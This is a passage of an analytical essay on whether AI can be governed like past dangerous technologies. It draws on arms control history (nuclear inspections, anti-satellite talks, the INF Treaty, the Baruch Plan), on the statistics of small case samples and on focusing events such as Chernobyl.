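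| Easy to distinguish | High | 16 | Warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles | Many agreements, relying on intelligence or restricted inspections |

They call the group with five episodes a "dead zone", because inspectors need a lot of access there and states have strong reasons to refuse it.

The counts are too small to prove that the two features interact. Among technologies that are hard to distinguish, states reached agreements in three of six episodes when integration was low and in one of five when it was high. A couple of different outcomes would close that gap. The one agreement in the dead zone is the BWC, which Vaynman and Volpe say supports their theory because the treaty has serious verification problems. Someone who regards the treaty as a success, as CNAS does, would count it as evidence against the theory. Vaynman and Volpe also assigned the ratings themselves, although they published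 their criteria and a case study of every episode.

Technologies that moved from one group to another provide better evidence because they allow a comparison between two periods with the same technology and main rivals.

### Nuclear plants and satellites

Nuclear technology has low distinguishability, since enrichment plants can serve both civilian and military purposes. An American intelligence estimate in 1963 described the early stages of the plutonium route as "scarcely distinguishable" from a peaceful programme. But the technology has few uses and usually sits apart from other military and industrial sites, so inspectors who visit a reactor learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to steal nuclear know-how, but they did not raise wider risks to German security. They also saw an advantage in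 showing Moscow that they were not building a bomb.

This comparison helps explain why nuclear inspections were possible. Optimists usually emphasise how easy it is to detect and measure uranium. Vaynman and Volpe add that states could let inspectors near it without too much risk.

Space technology began in the most favourable group. Early satellites did only a few things, and military and scientific ones looked and behaved differently from each other. American officials thought US intelligence could adequately verify compliance with the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit but does not provide for inspecting satellites.

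By the 1970s, a spacecraft able to dock with a satellite and repair it could also sabotage it. Armed forces had come to depend on satellites for targeting and navigation, and companies were starting to sell satellite services. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons and failed each time. Soviet negotiators wanted the limits to cover the American Space Shuttle, which the United States considered civilian. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban and that inspections could reveal too much about American military and civilian satellites.

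Worsening relations between the superpowers could also explain these failures, but the timing makes it harder to blame politics alone. The first talks had stalled well before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, and the same two governments signed a treaty limiting long-range missiles in June of that year.

Rockets moved in the opposite direction, and Vaynman's two studies disagree about why. The superpowers failed to agree on a freeze in missile numbers in 1964, but signed the first SALT agreement in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to spy satellites, which let the United States stop demanding inspections. Vaynman and Volpe point out that American satellites could already see the main Soviet launch sites in 1962. The difficulty then was that space rockets and missiles shared boosters and pads. By the early 1970s missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets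 had become larger and used well-known launch centres.

Satellites and the separation of missiles from space rockets would both have made cheating easier to detect, so the model cannot show which mattered more. A 1964 freeze would also have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States, which was a third obstacle. For AI, governments should invest in better monitoring if satellites made the difference, but they might get further by keeping military and commercial computing in different places if the separation did.

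### Whether AI is in the dead zone

Vaynman and Volpe conclude that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges". They expect military AI systems to look like civilian ones from the outside, with any differences hidden in the code. Inspectors would therefore need access to a system's inner workings, but AI is becoming part of so many weapons and products that states would be afraid to grant that access. They expect this problem to remain even if rivals come to agree about the dangers.

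In a related argument, NIPP (2026), an American policy institute, describes AI as a general-purpose capability and says that states compete over inputs such as chips, energy and skilled people. It argues that the United States and China are both mistaken in treating AI as a class of weapons that negotiators can count and cap.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments limit behaviour instead of capabilities. States could forbid certain actions and watch for their effects, without inspecting anyone's systems. They admit that nobody could respond until the damage had happened. This may be acceptable for limited harms that investigators can trace to a particular state, but it offers little protection against a single catastrophic use.

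Their dataset supports the verdict on AI only indirectly. It excludes technologies that only enable or improve weapons, such as electricity and microprocessors, and it also excludes communications and cryptography. Vaynman and Volpe describe AI as an enabling technology too, so their criteria would exclude much of it. They say that including such technologies would have strengthened their results, because most are hard to distinguish, widely used and not covered by any treaty. But they also say that states had little reason to want limits on them. The absence of treaties on electricity is therefore weak evidence about whether states could limit a technology they feared.

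Optimists can reply that Vaynman and Volpe are considering the wrong thing, because large training sites are visible even when military uses of AI are not. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, similarly considers training compute reasonable to monitor in the near term.

The reply is right about finding the sites but less convincing about what happens inside them. Vaynman and Volpe use "distinguishability" to mean how easily military use can be told from civilian use, and training clusters do badly on all four of its components. The same buildings, chips and methods can serve both purposes, and an operator can switch between them by loading different software.

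A rule covering every large training run, whatever its purpose, would avoid part of this difficulty, because inspectors would need to know only how much computing took place. Coe and Vaynman consider a similar solution for the interwar years. The great powers could have banned all mechanised vehicles to avoid having to tell tanks from tractors, but the loss to the civilian economy might have been too great. Limiting the largest training runs would be much less drastic, since few organisations carry them out, though those runs are among the most valuable in the industry.

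The high integration of AI is harder to overcome. To check a declared run, a monitor might want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what the training job looks like. Daley points out that this information could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, which sites do intelligence work and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable process.

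At best, then, the reply shows that large training sites belong with warships and aircraft rather than in the dead zone. States reached many agreements on weapons in that group, but most of those agreements relied on what could be seen from outside or limited inspectors to agreed places and times. A similar AI agreement might limit the number of very large data centres. Like other compute limits, it would weaken as algorithms improved or developers learned to split up training. It would also miss any capability gained by letting finished models compute for longer. "Insurmountable" seems too strong for rules on the largest training runs, but it may well be right for a general ban on military AI.

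### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but Soviet officials regarded compulsory visits as espionage. As Daley explains, both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not the results of scientific calculation. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspections.

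Opponents of a full ban also argued that a cheat could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but how useful it was depended on the geology, how well the builders contained the explosion and what other traces they left. Opponents chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and insisted that any remaining chance of cheating ruled out a treaty. Supporters stressed how difficult the method was and what would happen to a state caught using it.

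Daley expects similar arguments about AI, and thinks that the problems of verification will make one another worse:

1. A state that fears spying restricts what inspectors may see.
2. Its rival becomes less certain that it is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement in the rival state use this uncertainty to demand stronger proof.
4. Stronger proof requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the original fear of spying.

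AI could speed up this cycle. Software that helps find a secret training run can also extract more information from innocent records. A series of reports on chip use, for example, might reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, especially when combined with satellite images and data on hiring and power consumption. States would also have to consider what future systems might learn from records inspectors had stored. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis makes it easier to reach the floor, the transparency needed to verify compliance, but can also lower the ceiling, the transparency a state can safely accept.

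Daley imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare in advance every training run above a certain size. Development could continue, and each side would get some warning of what the other was doing. Even this modest agreement requires both sides to expect that no lead will last, because a leader that expected a permanent advantage from winning would have no reason to warn its rival.

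He proposes two ways to slow the cycle. One is "filterability", which means designing monitoring so that information about compliance stays separate from other information and the inspected state can check what inspectors collected and kept. He concedes that nobody yet knows whether this would work against a hostile state. The other is for experts from both sides to test possible methods of cheating beforehand, which would make it harder for opponents to invent new technical objections whenever an agreement was close.

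Daley gives good reasons to expect the cycle but does not measure its strength, and the INF Treaty shows that the cycle can reverse. Narrower inspections made the Soviet Union less afraid of spying, and the United States accepted that some violations might escape notice. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, also stress that governments change their minds about how much secrecy and proof they need. In joint experiments, American and Soviet scientists reached new conclusions about how well their instruments could measure nuclear tests. Panda lists avoiding worst-case thinking among nuclear verification's lessons for AI, and doing so would weaken the cycle at its third step.

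### Domestic politics and moments of opportunity

Technology alone cannot explain why the superpowers agreed on intermediate-range missiles in 1987 and not in 1983. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) looks for part of the answer in domestic politics. She has catalogued about 225 arms control agreements made since 1713, which makes them somewhat more common than wars between states. They range from disarmament imposed on defeated enemies to demilitarised zones, so most are not close precedents for limits on AI.

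Vaynman argues that agreements become more likely when political upheaval in one state, such as a new leader, a change of cabinet or public unrest, makes others less sure of its intentions. Uncertainty is greatest when a state thinks there is an even chance that its rival is strongly tempted to cheat, and lower when it puts that chance at 10% or 90%.

The effect of new doubts about the other side depends on what the state believed before. If it trusted the other side, doubt leads it to replace an informal understanding with a written agreement and light monitoring, which Vaynman calls hedging. If it was sure the other side would cheat, doubt makes an agreement worth trying, provided monitoring is strict. She calls this risking.

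The INF Treaty is her main example of an agreement reached at a time of high tension. In September 1987 Ronald Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel room and argued about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's falling popularity and his party's losses in the 1986 elections. The two leaders signed the treaty that December.

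Gorbachev turned out to want an agreement, so it is hard in this case to separate the effect of uncertainty from the effect of a real change in policy. Vaynman answers that foreign governments could not tell the difference at the time, and that upheaval makes agreements more likely on average, whether or not the new leaders are reformers. She supports this with a statistical analysis of the agreements she collected and with cases involving Egypt and Israel, and India and Pakistan.

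Her argument gives optimists a reason not to treat hostility between the United States and China as decisive. But a distrustful state will take the risk only with strict monitoring, so a political opening helps little unless inspectors already have methods that both sides can accept. Panda recommends starting the technical work now, even if an agreement seems unlikely. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing methods that later became part of the verification system for a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests. Daley thinks AI is changing too fast for such a long effort and suggests short rounds of testing, which could begin unofficially or separately in each country.

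## What a few selected cases can prove

Most arguments about governing AI rest on a few cases. The 43 works that Hatz reviewed all draw lessons from nuclear history, so together they are closer to one case than to 43 separate pieces of evidence. Studies that compare technologies or agreements on a checklist often cover only four or five. With so few cases, many explanations fit the record equally well. Researchers make this problem worse when they choose cases based on their outcomes.

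### More explanations than cases

Suppose six yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a technology's inputs are scarce and whether outsiders can see violations, might affect whether governments can control it. These conditions can combine in 64 ways. Five technologies cover at most five of these combinations, and even the 29 episodes that Vaynman and Volpe collected would leave at least 35 without an example.

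A complete theory would have to predict success or failure for all 64 combinations. If the five technologies each have a different combination, more than 500 quadrillion (2⁵⁹) sets of predictions fit them perfectly. Nearly all of these are absurd, but analysts reject them because of what they already believe about technology and politics. Optimists and pessimists start with different beliefs.

Conditions can also match the outcomes by luck. If a coin toss decided whether each condition was present in each case, there would be a 32% chance that at least one of the six perfectly matched either success or failure across the five cases. With twenty conditions, the chance would be 72%.

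The political scientist Arend Lijphart discussed this problem of "many variables, small N" (N is the number of cases) in *Comparative politics and the comparative method*. He later concluded that researchers can address it only by finding more cases or by comparing very similar cases, which reduces the number of variables. Vaynman and Volpe reduce the number of variables by comparing space technology before and after 1970, because the main rivals stayed the same.

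In 1991 the sociologist Stanley Lieberson showed how much researchers must assume to find causes by comparing a few cases. Many researchers use methods that the philosopher John Stuart Mill described in the nineteenth century. Under Mill's "method of difference," for example, if two cases end differently and differ in only one condition, that condition is the cause. Lieberson applied it to car accidents. One drunk driver runs a red light and hits a car coming from the side. Another drunk driver runs a red light when no car is coming and has no accident. By this method, the other car caused the accident, and the alcohol and the red light did not, because they were present both times.

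The method works only if causes always produce their effects, each outcome has one cause, causes do not interact, and no case is misclassified. Technology control probably violates all four assumptions. *The strange career of Millian methods in comparative social science* (Kurzman, 2025) points out that Mill explicitly rejected such methods for social science. Lieberson's criticism has less force against historians who trace decisions within a single case. For instance, the captured Iraqi recordings are evidence about why officials obstructed inspectors, regardless of what happened in other countries.

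### Estimating a success rate from five cases

Imagine a researcher who wants to know how often attempts to govern dangerous technologies succeed, and who has five cases, three of them successes. Before looking at the cases, the researcher treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After s successes in n cases, the average estimate is then

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

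For three successes in five attempts, the estimated success rate is 4/7, or about 0.57. There is a 90% chance that the true rate lies between about 0.27 and 0.85. That range extends from nearly three in four attempts failing to more than five in six succeeding.

If the researcher reclassifies one success as a failure, the estimate drops from above one half to 3/7, or 0.43. The Biological Weapons Convention could be that case, since CNAS counts it as a success and Wasil and colleagues treat it as a failure.

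People rarely start with a uniform prior. The table also includes an optimist who starts with an estimate of 0.8 and a pessimist who starts with 0.2, each as confident as if they had already seen ten cases.

| Record | Estimate with a uniform prior | 90% interval | Optimist's new estimate | Pessimist's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 successes in 5 | 0.57 | 0.27 to 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| 2 successes in 5 | 0.43 | 0.15 to 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
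| 30 successes in 50 | 0.60 | 0.48 to 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

After five cases, the optimist and the pessimist are still 0.4 apart, even though they agree on every fact and neither has reasoned badly. Fifty cases would bring them within 0.1 of each other.

### Cases that affect one another

These calculations assume that the cases are independent, but governments learn from earlier failures. China's first nuclear test in 1964 surprised both superpowers and led them to create the NPT together, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* After India's test in 1974, the CIA listed ten more countries that might build a bomb. Exporters then tightened their controls, and the NPT had grown from 46 members to 91 by its 1975 conference, according to Asterisk. India's test is therefore part of the reason other countries did not get the bomb.

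Cases with positively correlated outcomes provide less information than the same number of independent cases. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of 0.3, five cases provide about as much information as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.3), or 2.3, independent ones. Adding more cases with the same correlation would never raise that figure above about 3.3.

The calculations also assume that all the cases come from one population, with the same causes operating throughout. Kaplow (2024), in *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation*, doubts this even for nuclear weapons. Most researchers assume that the same factors led states to seek the bomb in 2010 as in 1945, although the technology has become easier to get, the strategic environment has changed and a non-proliferation regime now exists. To see whether the factors have changed, Kaplow trains statistical models on a moving window of years instead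 of on the whole period. Putting battleships, ciphers and AI models in one sample is a much bigger step than combining nuclear cases from 1945 and 2010, which may themselves not belong together.

### Choosing cases by their outcome

Optimists study nuclear weapons largely because the weapons stayed rare, while pessimists study encryption largely because it spread. Geddes (1990) explains in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* that researchers who choose cases by their outcome can discover what those cases have in common, but cannot tell whether cases with the opposite outcome have it too.

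Geddes's main example is economic growth. Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico all grew quickly while their governments kept workers under control, and many scholars concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with growth in income per person from 1960 to 1982. In East Asia, repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. Across the developing world it accounted for only 7%, and growth was slightly lower where repression was higher. Slow-growing countries had repressed their workers just as often as fast-growing ones. She cautions that this simple test cannot prove the theory false, because other factors might be hiding a real effect.

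The East Asian result shows that researchers can introduce selection bias without meaning to. Researchers who specialise in a region do not deliberately choose cases by growth rate, but East Asian economies grew unusually fast, so choosing the region had much the same effect. Studies of arms control agreements have a similar bias, because they include only technologies on which states agreed to something. Famous technologies are probably a biased sample too.

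The conclusion of a history can also depend on when it ends. The economist Albert Hirschman argued that competing groups in Chile would learn that pushing up prices and wages was futile, and that inflation would come under control. His data ended in 1961, after inflation had fallen from 33% in 1959 to 5% and then risen to 10%. Geddes extended the series to 1972 and found no sign that anyone had learned this lesson. A history of encryption controls that ended in 1985 would have supported the optimists. The nuclear record may also look different in thirty years.

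Geddes's rule does not apply to claims about necessary conditions, which researchers can test on successes alone. To test claims about what makes success more likely, researchers also need failures. For example, Geddes tested Theda Skocpol's theory and found that only one of eight serious military defeats in the Latin American countries she examined led to a revolution within twenty years, so defeat does not guarantee revolution. But Sekhon defends Skocpol on the grounds that the periods without a recent defeat were far more numerous and produced only two clear revolutions.

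Other political scientists accept the danger but think small studies do more than suggest hypotheses. The Comparative Politics Newsletter (1998) points out that scholars with large datasets routinely return to a few cases to check their concepts, measurements and causal claims. In research on why democracies rarely fight each other, for example, case studies followed early statistical work. The same sequence would help with technology control, where even the meaning of "success" is disputed.

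### Deterred programmes and hidden violations

Some of the most important evidence may be missing from the record. Miller (2014) argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that sanctions against nuclear programmes look ineffective because their successes are invisible. After the US Congress made the threat of sanctions credible in the late 1970s, states that depended heavily on American trade or protection had good reason not to start a programme. The states that did start one were mostly isolated regimes with little to lose, and sanctions rarely stopped them.

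Studying only the sanctions that governments impose can greatly understate how well a sanctions policy works. Suppose twenty states want a nuclear bomb and the threat of sanctions deters sixteen of them. The other four start programmes, and governments impose sanctions on all four but stop only one. The success rate among imposed sanctions is one in four, although the policy worked on seventeen states out of twenty.

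Miller tested the argument with data on countries from 1950 to 2000, a new list of American sanctions and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller* says that nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple did so afterwards. A government without a programme may not have wanted one, so Miller argues that the pattern should depend on how much a state relied on the United States. The profile reports a high correlation between dependence and restraint. Reviewers in ISSF's *Roundtable 11 9*, a scholarly discussion of his later book, found the case for sanctions convincing. However, export controls and NPT membership were expanding in the same years, so the timing alone cannot show how much of the decline was due to sanctions.

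If Miller is right, lists of smuggled AI chips may understate what chip controls achieve, because they omit projects that governments or companies decided not to start. But secrecy can also hide failures. A researcher who counted violations of the Biological Weapons Convention in 1988 would have missed the true scale of the Soviet programme.

Histories of technology also tend to leave out things that nobody built. AI Impacts, a research group, has looked for technologies that people have largely not developed despite apparently strong incentives to do so. Katja Grace, one of its founders, lists human cloning, geoengineering and vaccines against strep A bacteria as examples. American regulators blocked human trials of those vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about half a million people a year.

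Such cases are a useful correction to Suleyman's claim that useful technologies nearly always spread. But they cannot show how often restraint occurs, because the people who collected them were looking for it. The strength of the incentives is also hard to judge when nobody ever sold the product, and some of the restraint was only a delay.

### When compliance proves little

In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states may comply with treaties because the treaties require so little. They were replying to scholars who had observed that states keep most of their treaty promises, and inferred that treaties work without much enforcement. They defined a treaty's depth as how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. A government that plans to build 100 missiles and then accepts a limit of 120 will comply perfectly, but the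 treaty has changed nothing. Deeper agreements give states more reason to cheat and therefore need stronger enforcement.

Their argument implies that high compliance is weak evidence of success, but it does not show that any particular treaty is shallow. *Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) accepts that governments do not join treaties at random, and adds that this should be expected unless governments make promises frivolously. This selection does not imply that the promises have no effect.

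It is hard to tell how much the NPT has limited proliferation. Some members never wanted a bomb. Others did, but joined under pressure, and inspections then hindered them. In a few countries, leaders with nuclear ambitions may have inherited a treaty an earlier government had signed. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* notes that all of these governments have reason to claim they never wanted a bomb. Of the 13 quantitative studies it cites, six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

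In 2016, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu made the most advanced attempt to solve this problem. They used measurable facts about each country to estimate how likely it was to ratify the treaty in each year, then compared members with non-members that looked similar. Non-members were nearly six times as likely to pursue nuclear weapons in a given year, with an estimated chance of 6.65%, against 1.14% for members.

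Matching works only on things that researchers can observe, and a government that wants a bomb tries to hide it. Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledge this and calculate that a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. Historians also disagree about when secret programmes began and ended. Because so few states have acquired weapons, reclassifying a handful of events can change the results of such studies. CSIS considers the study strong evidence but doubts that statistics can ever settle the question, because nobody can assign treaty membership at random.

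The case histories support the same conclusion as the statistics. According to CSIS, no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the NPT and its inspections, and North Korea withdrew three years before its first test. It seems more likely than not that the treaty prevented some proliferation, although the sixfold figure is probably less precise than its decimal places imply.

### What larger datasets have found

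Explaining past proliferation is easier than predicting it. In 2015 the political scientist Mark Bell examined 31 variables that earlier studies had considered important causes of nuclear proliferation. He used three methods:

- **Extreme bounds analysis** repeats a statistical test with many different combinations of other variables, to see whether a result survives.
- **Cross-validation** fits a model to part of the data and checks its predictions on the rest.
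- **Random forests** combine the predictions of many decision trees, which can pick up interactions that simpler models miss.

Only a minority of the variables Bell tested explained the existing pattern of nuclear proliferation well, and even fewer improved predictions. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to forecast the governance of AI from a checklist of factors, since proliferation is among the most thoroughly studied cases of technology control. But a weak correlation does not prove that a variable has no effect. A threat that deters nearly everyone leaves few programmes to analyse, and a cause that mattered in 1960 but not in 1990 may look weak in data that combine both periods. Bell's results show that the statistical findings are fragile, but they do not show that policy made no difference.

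For a much broader review in 2022, Steven Hoffman and colleagues searched about 24,000 records and found 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects, as Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* recounts. Only 82 gave enough detail for the researchers to combine their results, and these covered 53 treaties. Trade and finance treaties consistently had the effects their members intended, but environmental, human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security treaties showed no significant effect in the intended direction.

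In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman found that enforcement, through measures such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only treaty design feature that seemed to help outside trade and finance. They found no such benefit from procedures for complaints, oversight or transparency. The study's protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, specified comparisons by policy area and enforcement in advance, which makes it less likely that the researchers searched their data for a striking pattern.

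Pessimists could reasonably cite these results against an AI treaty that relies on monitoring alone. But the results are a poor guide to arms control between two rivals, because the review covered only treaties with more than two countries and so left out the American and Soviet missile agreements. To combine outcomes as different as trade flows and child labour, the researchers converted them to a standard statistical score that mainly measures how clearly a result differs from zero. The score can show whether treaties had detectable effects, but is less informative about whether those effects were large enough to matter.

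Failing to find an effect also does not show that there was none, and Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that some treaties may lack good studies. The selection problem appears again in the finding that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with worse human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for diplomatic credit, knowing that breaches have few consequences.

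The finding that treaties negotiated among fewer countries tended to have larger effects is better news for optimists, because an agreement on training frontier models might need only a few members at first. The larger effects could arise because small groups accept more demanding terms, or because they already agree.

### Learning from a small sample

A single case can refute a claim that something is impossible or that it always happens. Nuclear weapons refute the claim that every militarily valuable technology spreads to every country able to build it. One failure would likewise refute the claim that states can always control technologies with scarce inputs. Few serious writers make claims this absolute, but people arguing about AI often treat weaker versions as if they were laws.

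Cases are especially informative when they go against expectations. Oxford University Press' *Small n-Methods* describes how a theory loses support when it fails in a case where it should have worked, and gains support when it succeeds where it looked likely to fail. By this standard, the success of nuclear controls only modestly supports the theory that scarce inputs make technologies governable, because uranium was a favourable case. The spread of encryption does not test that theory, since encryption needed no scarce input. Restraint in a technology that is cheap, useful and easy to hide would be more surprising and do more to weaken the pessimists' argument.

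Close study can also reveal how a policy worked. British officials rejected inspections between the wars because they feared exposing weakness, a reason that a count of treaties would not have revealed. Negotiators can look for the same fear in present governments, though they still have to find out how common it is.

Even five cases can rule out extreme estimates of how often attempts to govern dangerous technologies succeed. With a uniform prior, three successes in five leave about a 0.1% chance that the true success rate is below 0.1 and about a 0.2% chance that it is above 0.95. Allowing for correlation between cases would make these probabilities less extreme, and biased selection could shift them a long way in either direction. Even so, it is hard to defend the belief that such attempts almost never work or almost always do.

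## Disasters and other shocks as turning points

Governments sometimes accept within months what they have refused for years. India's 1974 nuclear test and the 1991 discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme both led to rules that had previously lacked support. Comparative studies usually leave out such changes because they give each technology a single verdict on whether it is governable. Optimists and pessimists about AI therefore also need a view on what would follow a serious AI accident or attack. Many people who work on AI risk call such an event a "warning shot" if it is frightening enough to change minds but small enough to survive.

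A shock changes beliefs about a technology's danger and makes it politically riskier to do nothing, but it doesn't make the technology easier to inspect. For a short time, politicians may also pass proposals that somebody has already prepared.

### How an event gets onto the agenda

Political scientists call these shocks focusing events. John Kingdon, who introduced the term in 1984, argued that policy can change when public attention to a problem, a ready solution and a favourable political mood come together. Thomas Birkland later defined the idea more strictly so that researchers could test it. Under his definition, which DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues explain in *During Disaster* (2021), a potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, and it does harm or reveals that harm is possible. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and officials and the public learn of the event at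 almost the same time.

Birkland calls these "potential" focusing events because nobody can know beforehand how much influence an event will have. Birkland (1998) found in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* that most of them change which issues dominate a policy field, and that interest groups often fight afterwards to widen or contain the debate. Attention does not always lead to new rules. The Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, but American school shootings attract enormous attention and seldom change policy. According to DeLeo and colleagues, a single event rarely creates an opportunity for reform, and repeated experience of the same problem more often does. A new law does not prove that anyone has learned from a disaster, because many such laws only give existing agencies more money.

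DeLeo and colleagues conclude that COVID-19 did not fit the definition, even though it dominated Congress and the news. It spread gradually and everywhere, and experts had expected a pandemic. Some harms from AI, such as fraud or job losses, could build up in the same way.

The public may also be getting harder to shock. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* compared Google searches for 18 hurricanes, six each from before, during and after the pandemic, and found significantly less interest in the later storms. It attributes this to misinformation, political polarisation and the sheer quantity of news. But six storms per period is a small sample, and the storms differed.

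### Six shocks and what followed

| Shock | International response | Time taken | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | A hotline between Washington and Moscow, then a partial ban on nuclear tests | 8 and 10 months | Test-ban talks since 1958 |
| India's nuclear test, May 1974 | The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published its guidelines in 1978 | Under 4 years | Talks among exporters since 1971 |
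| Sverdlovsk anthrax leak, April 1979 | No inspections | – | Very little |
| Chernobyl reactor accident, April 1986 | Conventions on notifying other countries and helping them | 5 months | Voluntary IAEA guidelines from 1984 and 1985 |
| Discovery of Iraq's programme, 1991 | The Additional Protocol, 1997 | 6 years | Little on finding undeclared sites |
| Anthrax letters in the United States, autumn 2001 | No inspections | – | A draft protocol, which Washington had just rejected |

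The Soviet government tried to conceal the accidents at both Chernobyl and Sverdlovsk. It announced the Chernobyl accident more than two days later, and only after instruments at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Other countries could then confirm for themselves what had happened. At Sverdlovsk, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western experts disagreed about whether to believe them. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992, thirteen years after the leak, which was too late for it to become a focusing event.

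Chernobyl also showed many governments that they were in danger themselves, as the missile crisis had shown both superpowers. In a study that Hatz reviews, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only once the United States and the Soviet Union were vulnerable to each other and both gained from limiting the further spread of nuclear weapons.

A remedy that is ready when a disaster strikes helps only if it addresses that kind of disaster. The anthrax letters killed five people within weeks of the attacks of 11 September, but the draft protocol that the United States had rejected that July was meant to detect secret government weapons programmes. The FBI eventually blamed the letters on a scientist at a US Army laboratory, who died before he could stand trial. Congress tightened the rules on who could handle dangerous microbes, which suited that threat better than international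 inspections.

Reforms came much faster when they could build on earlier work. Diplomats could turn existing IAEA guidelines into binding conventions after Chernobyl, but after the discovery in Iraq, the agency first had to develop and test ways of finding sites a state had not declared.

The agreements reached fastest also required the least of their members. The hotline cost very little, the Chernobyl conventions mainly required countries to share information and cooperate, and the 1963 treaty left out underground tests after the two sides failed to agree on inspections. In Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's terms, these agreements were fairly shallow, while the Additional Protocol was deeper and took much longer. A few months of public attention may be enough to pass a simple reporting rule, but intrusive inspections probably need technical work that begins before the shock or continues long after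 public interest fades.

These six cases cannot show which differences mattered most. Both failures concern biological weapons, which may be too hard to inspect. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* attributes the convention's continuing lack of verification to the number of parties with a stake in it, the spread of research capability and the overlap between civilian and military work, all of which are also problems for AI.

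### Hiroshima and the Baruch Plan

The bombing of Hiroshima had a clear cause and a terrible effect, and within eight months the United States had produced a detailed plan for international control of atomic energy. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) examine why the plan still failed.

Some scientists had seen the problem before anyone used the atomic bomb. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and then Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start negotiating. Churchill responded that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes". Two years later, international control was official American policy. Many people expected atomic bombs to destroy whole cities in the next major war, and the last one had made ordinary diplomacy look inadequate. Governments were already creating new institutions such as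 the United Nations. The scientists who had built the bomb had great prestige, and many of them campaigned for control.

In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. Its consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that inspections alone would not be enough. They proposed that a UN Atomic Development Authority should own all the raw material for nuclear fuel and run every dangerous facility, while countries kept their own power stations. The authority would spread its plants across several countries so that no country would gain too much if the scheme collapsed. Oppenheimer also hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by adding an isotope that would make it useless in bombs, but this proved technically impossible.

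President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives found him acceptable. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the committee and changed its plan in several ways:

- Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack.
- No member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator.
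- Private companies would keep much of the mining and refining.
- A survey of Soviet resources would come first, while the United States would give up its bombs only at the end.

Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium supplies. Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to proceed.

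A few days after Baruch's speech in June 1946, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed almost the reverse: all countries would destroy their atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect, punish violators under their own laws and keep the veto. By then American leaders had largely given up on agreement, and both sides were negotiating mainly for propaganda. In December ten countries voted for the Baruch Plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was widely understood as a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

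Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that any one of several causes might have been enough. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb and opposed foreign inspectors. Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, usually predicted that the American monopoly would last twenty years, and secrecy rules kept better-informed scientists from challenging him. In February 1946, news of Soviet spies turned many Americans against cooperation.

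Zaidi and Dafoe think better policymaking would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. They think success would have required very different circumstances, such as equal military power or fewer conflicts of interest in Europe and Asia. They also caution that because this was a single episode, officials' reasoning is better evidence than the outcome.

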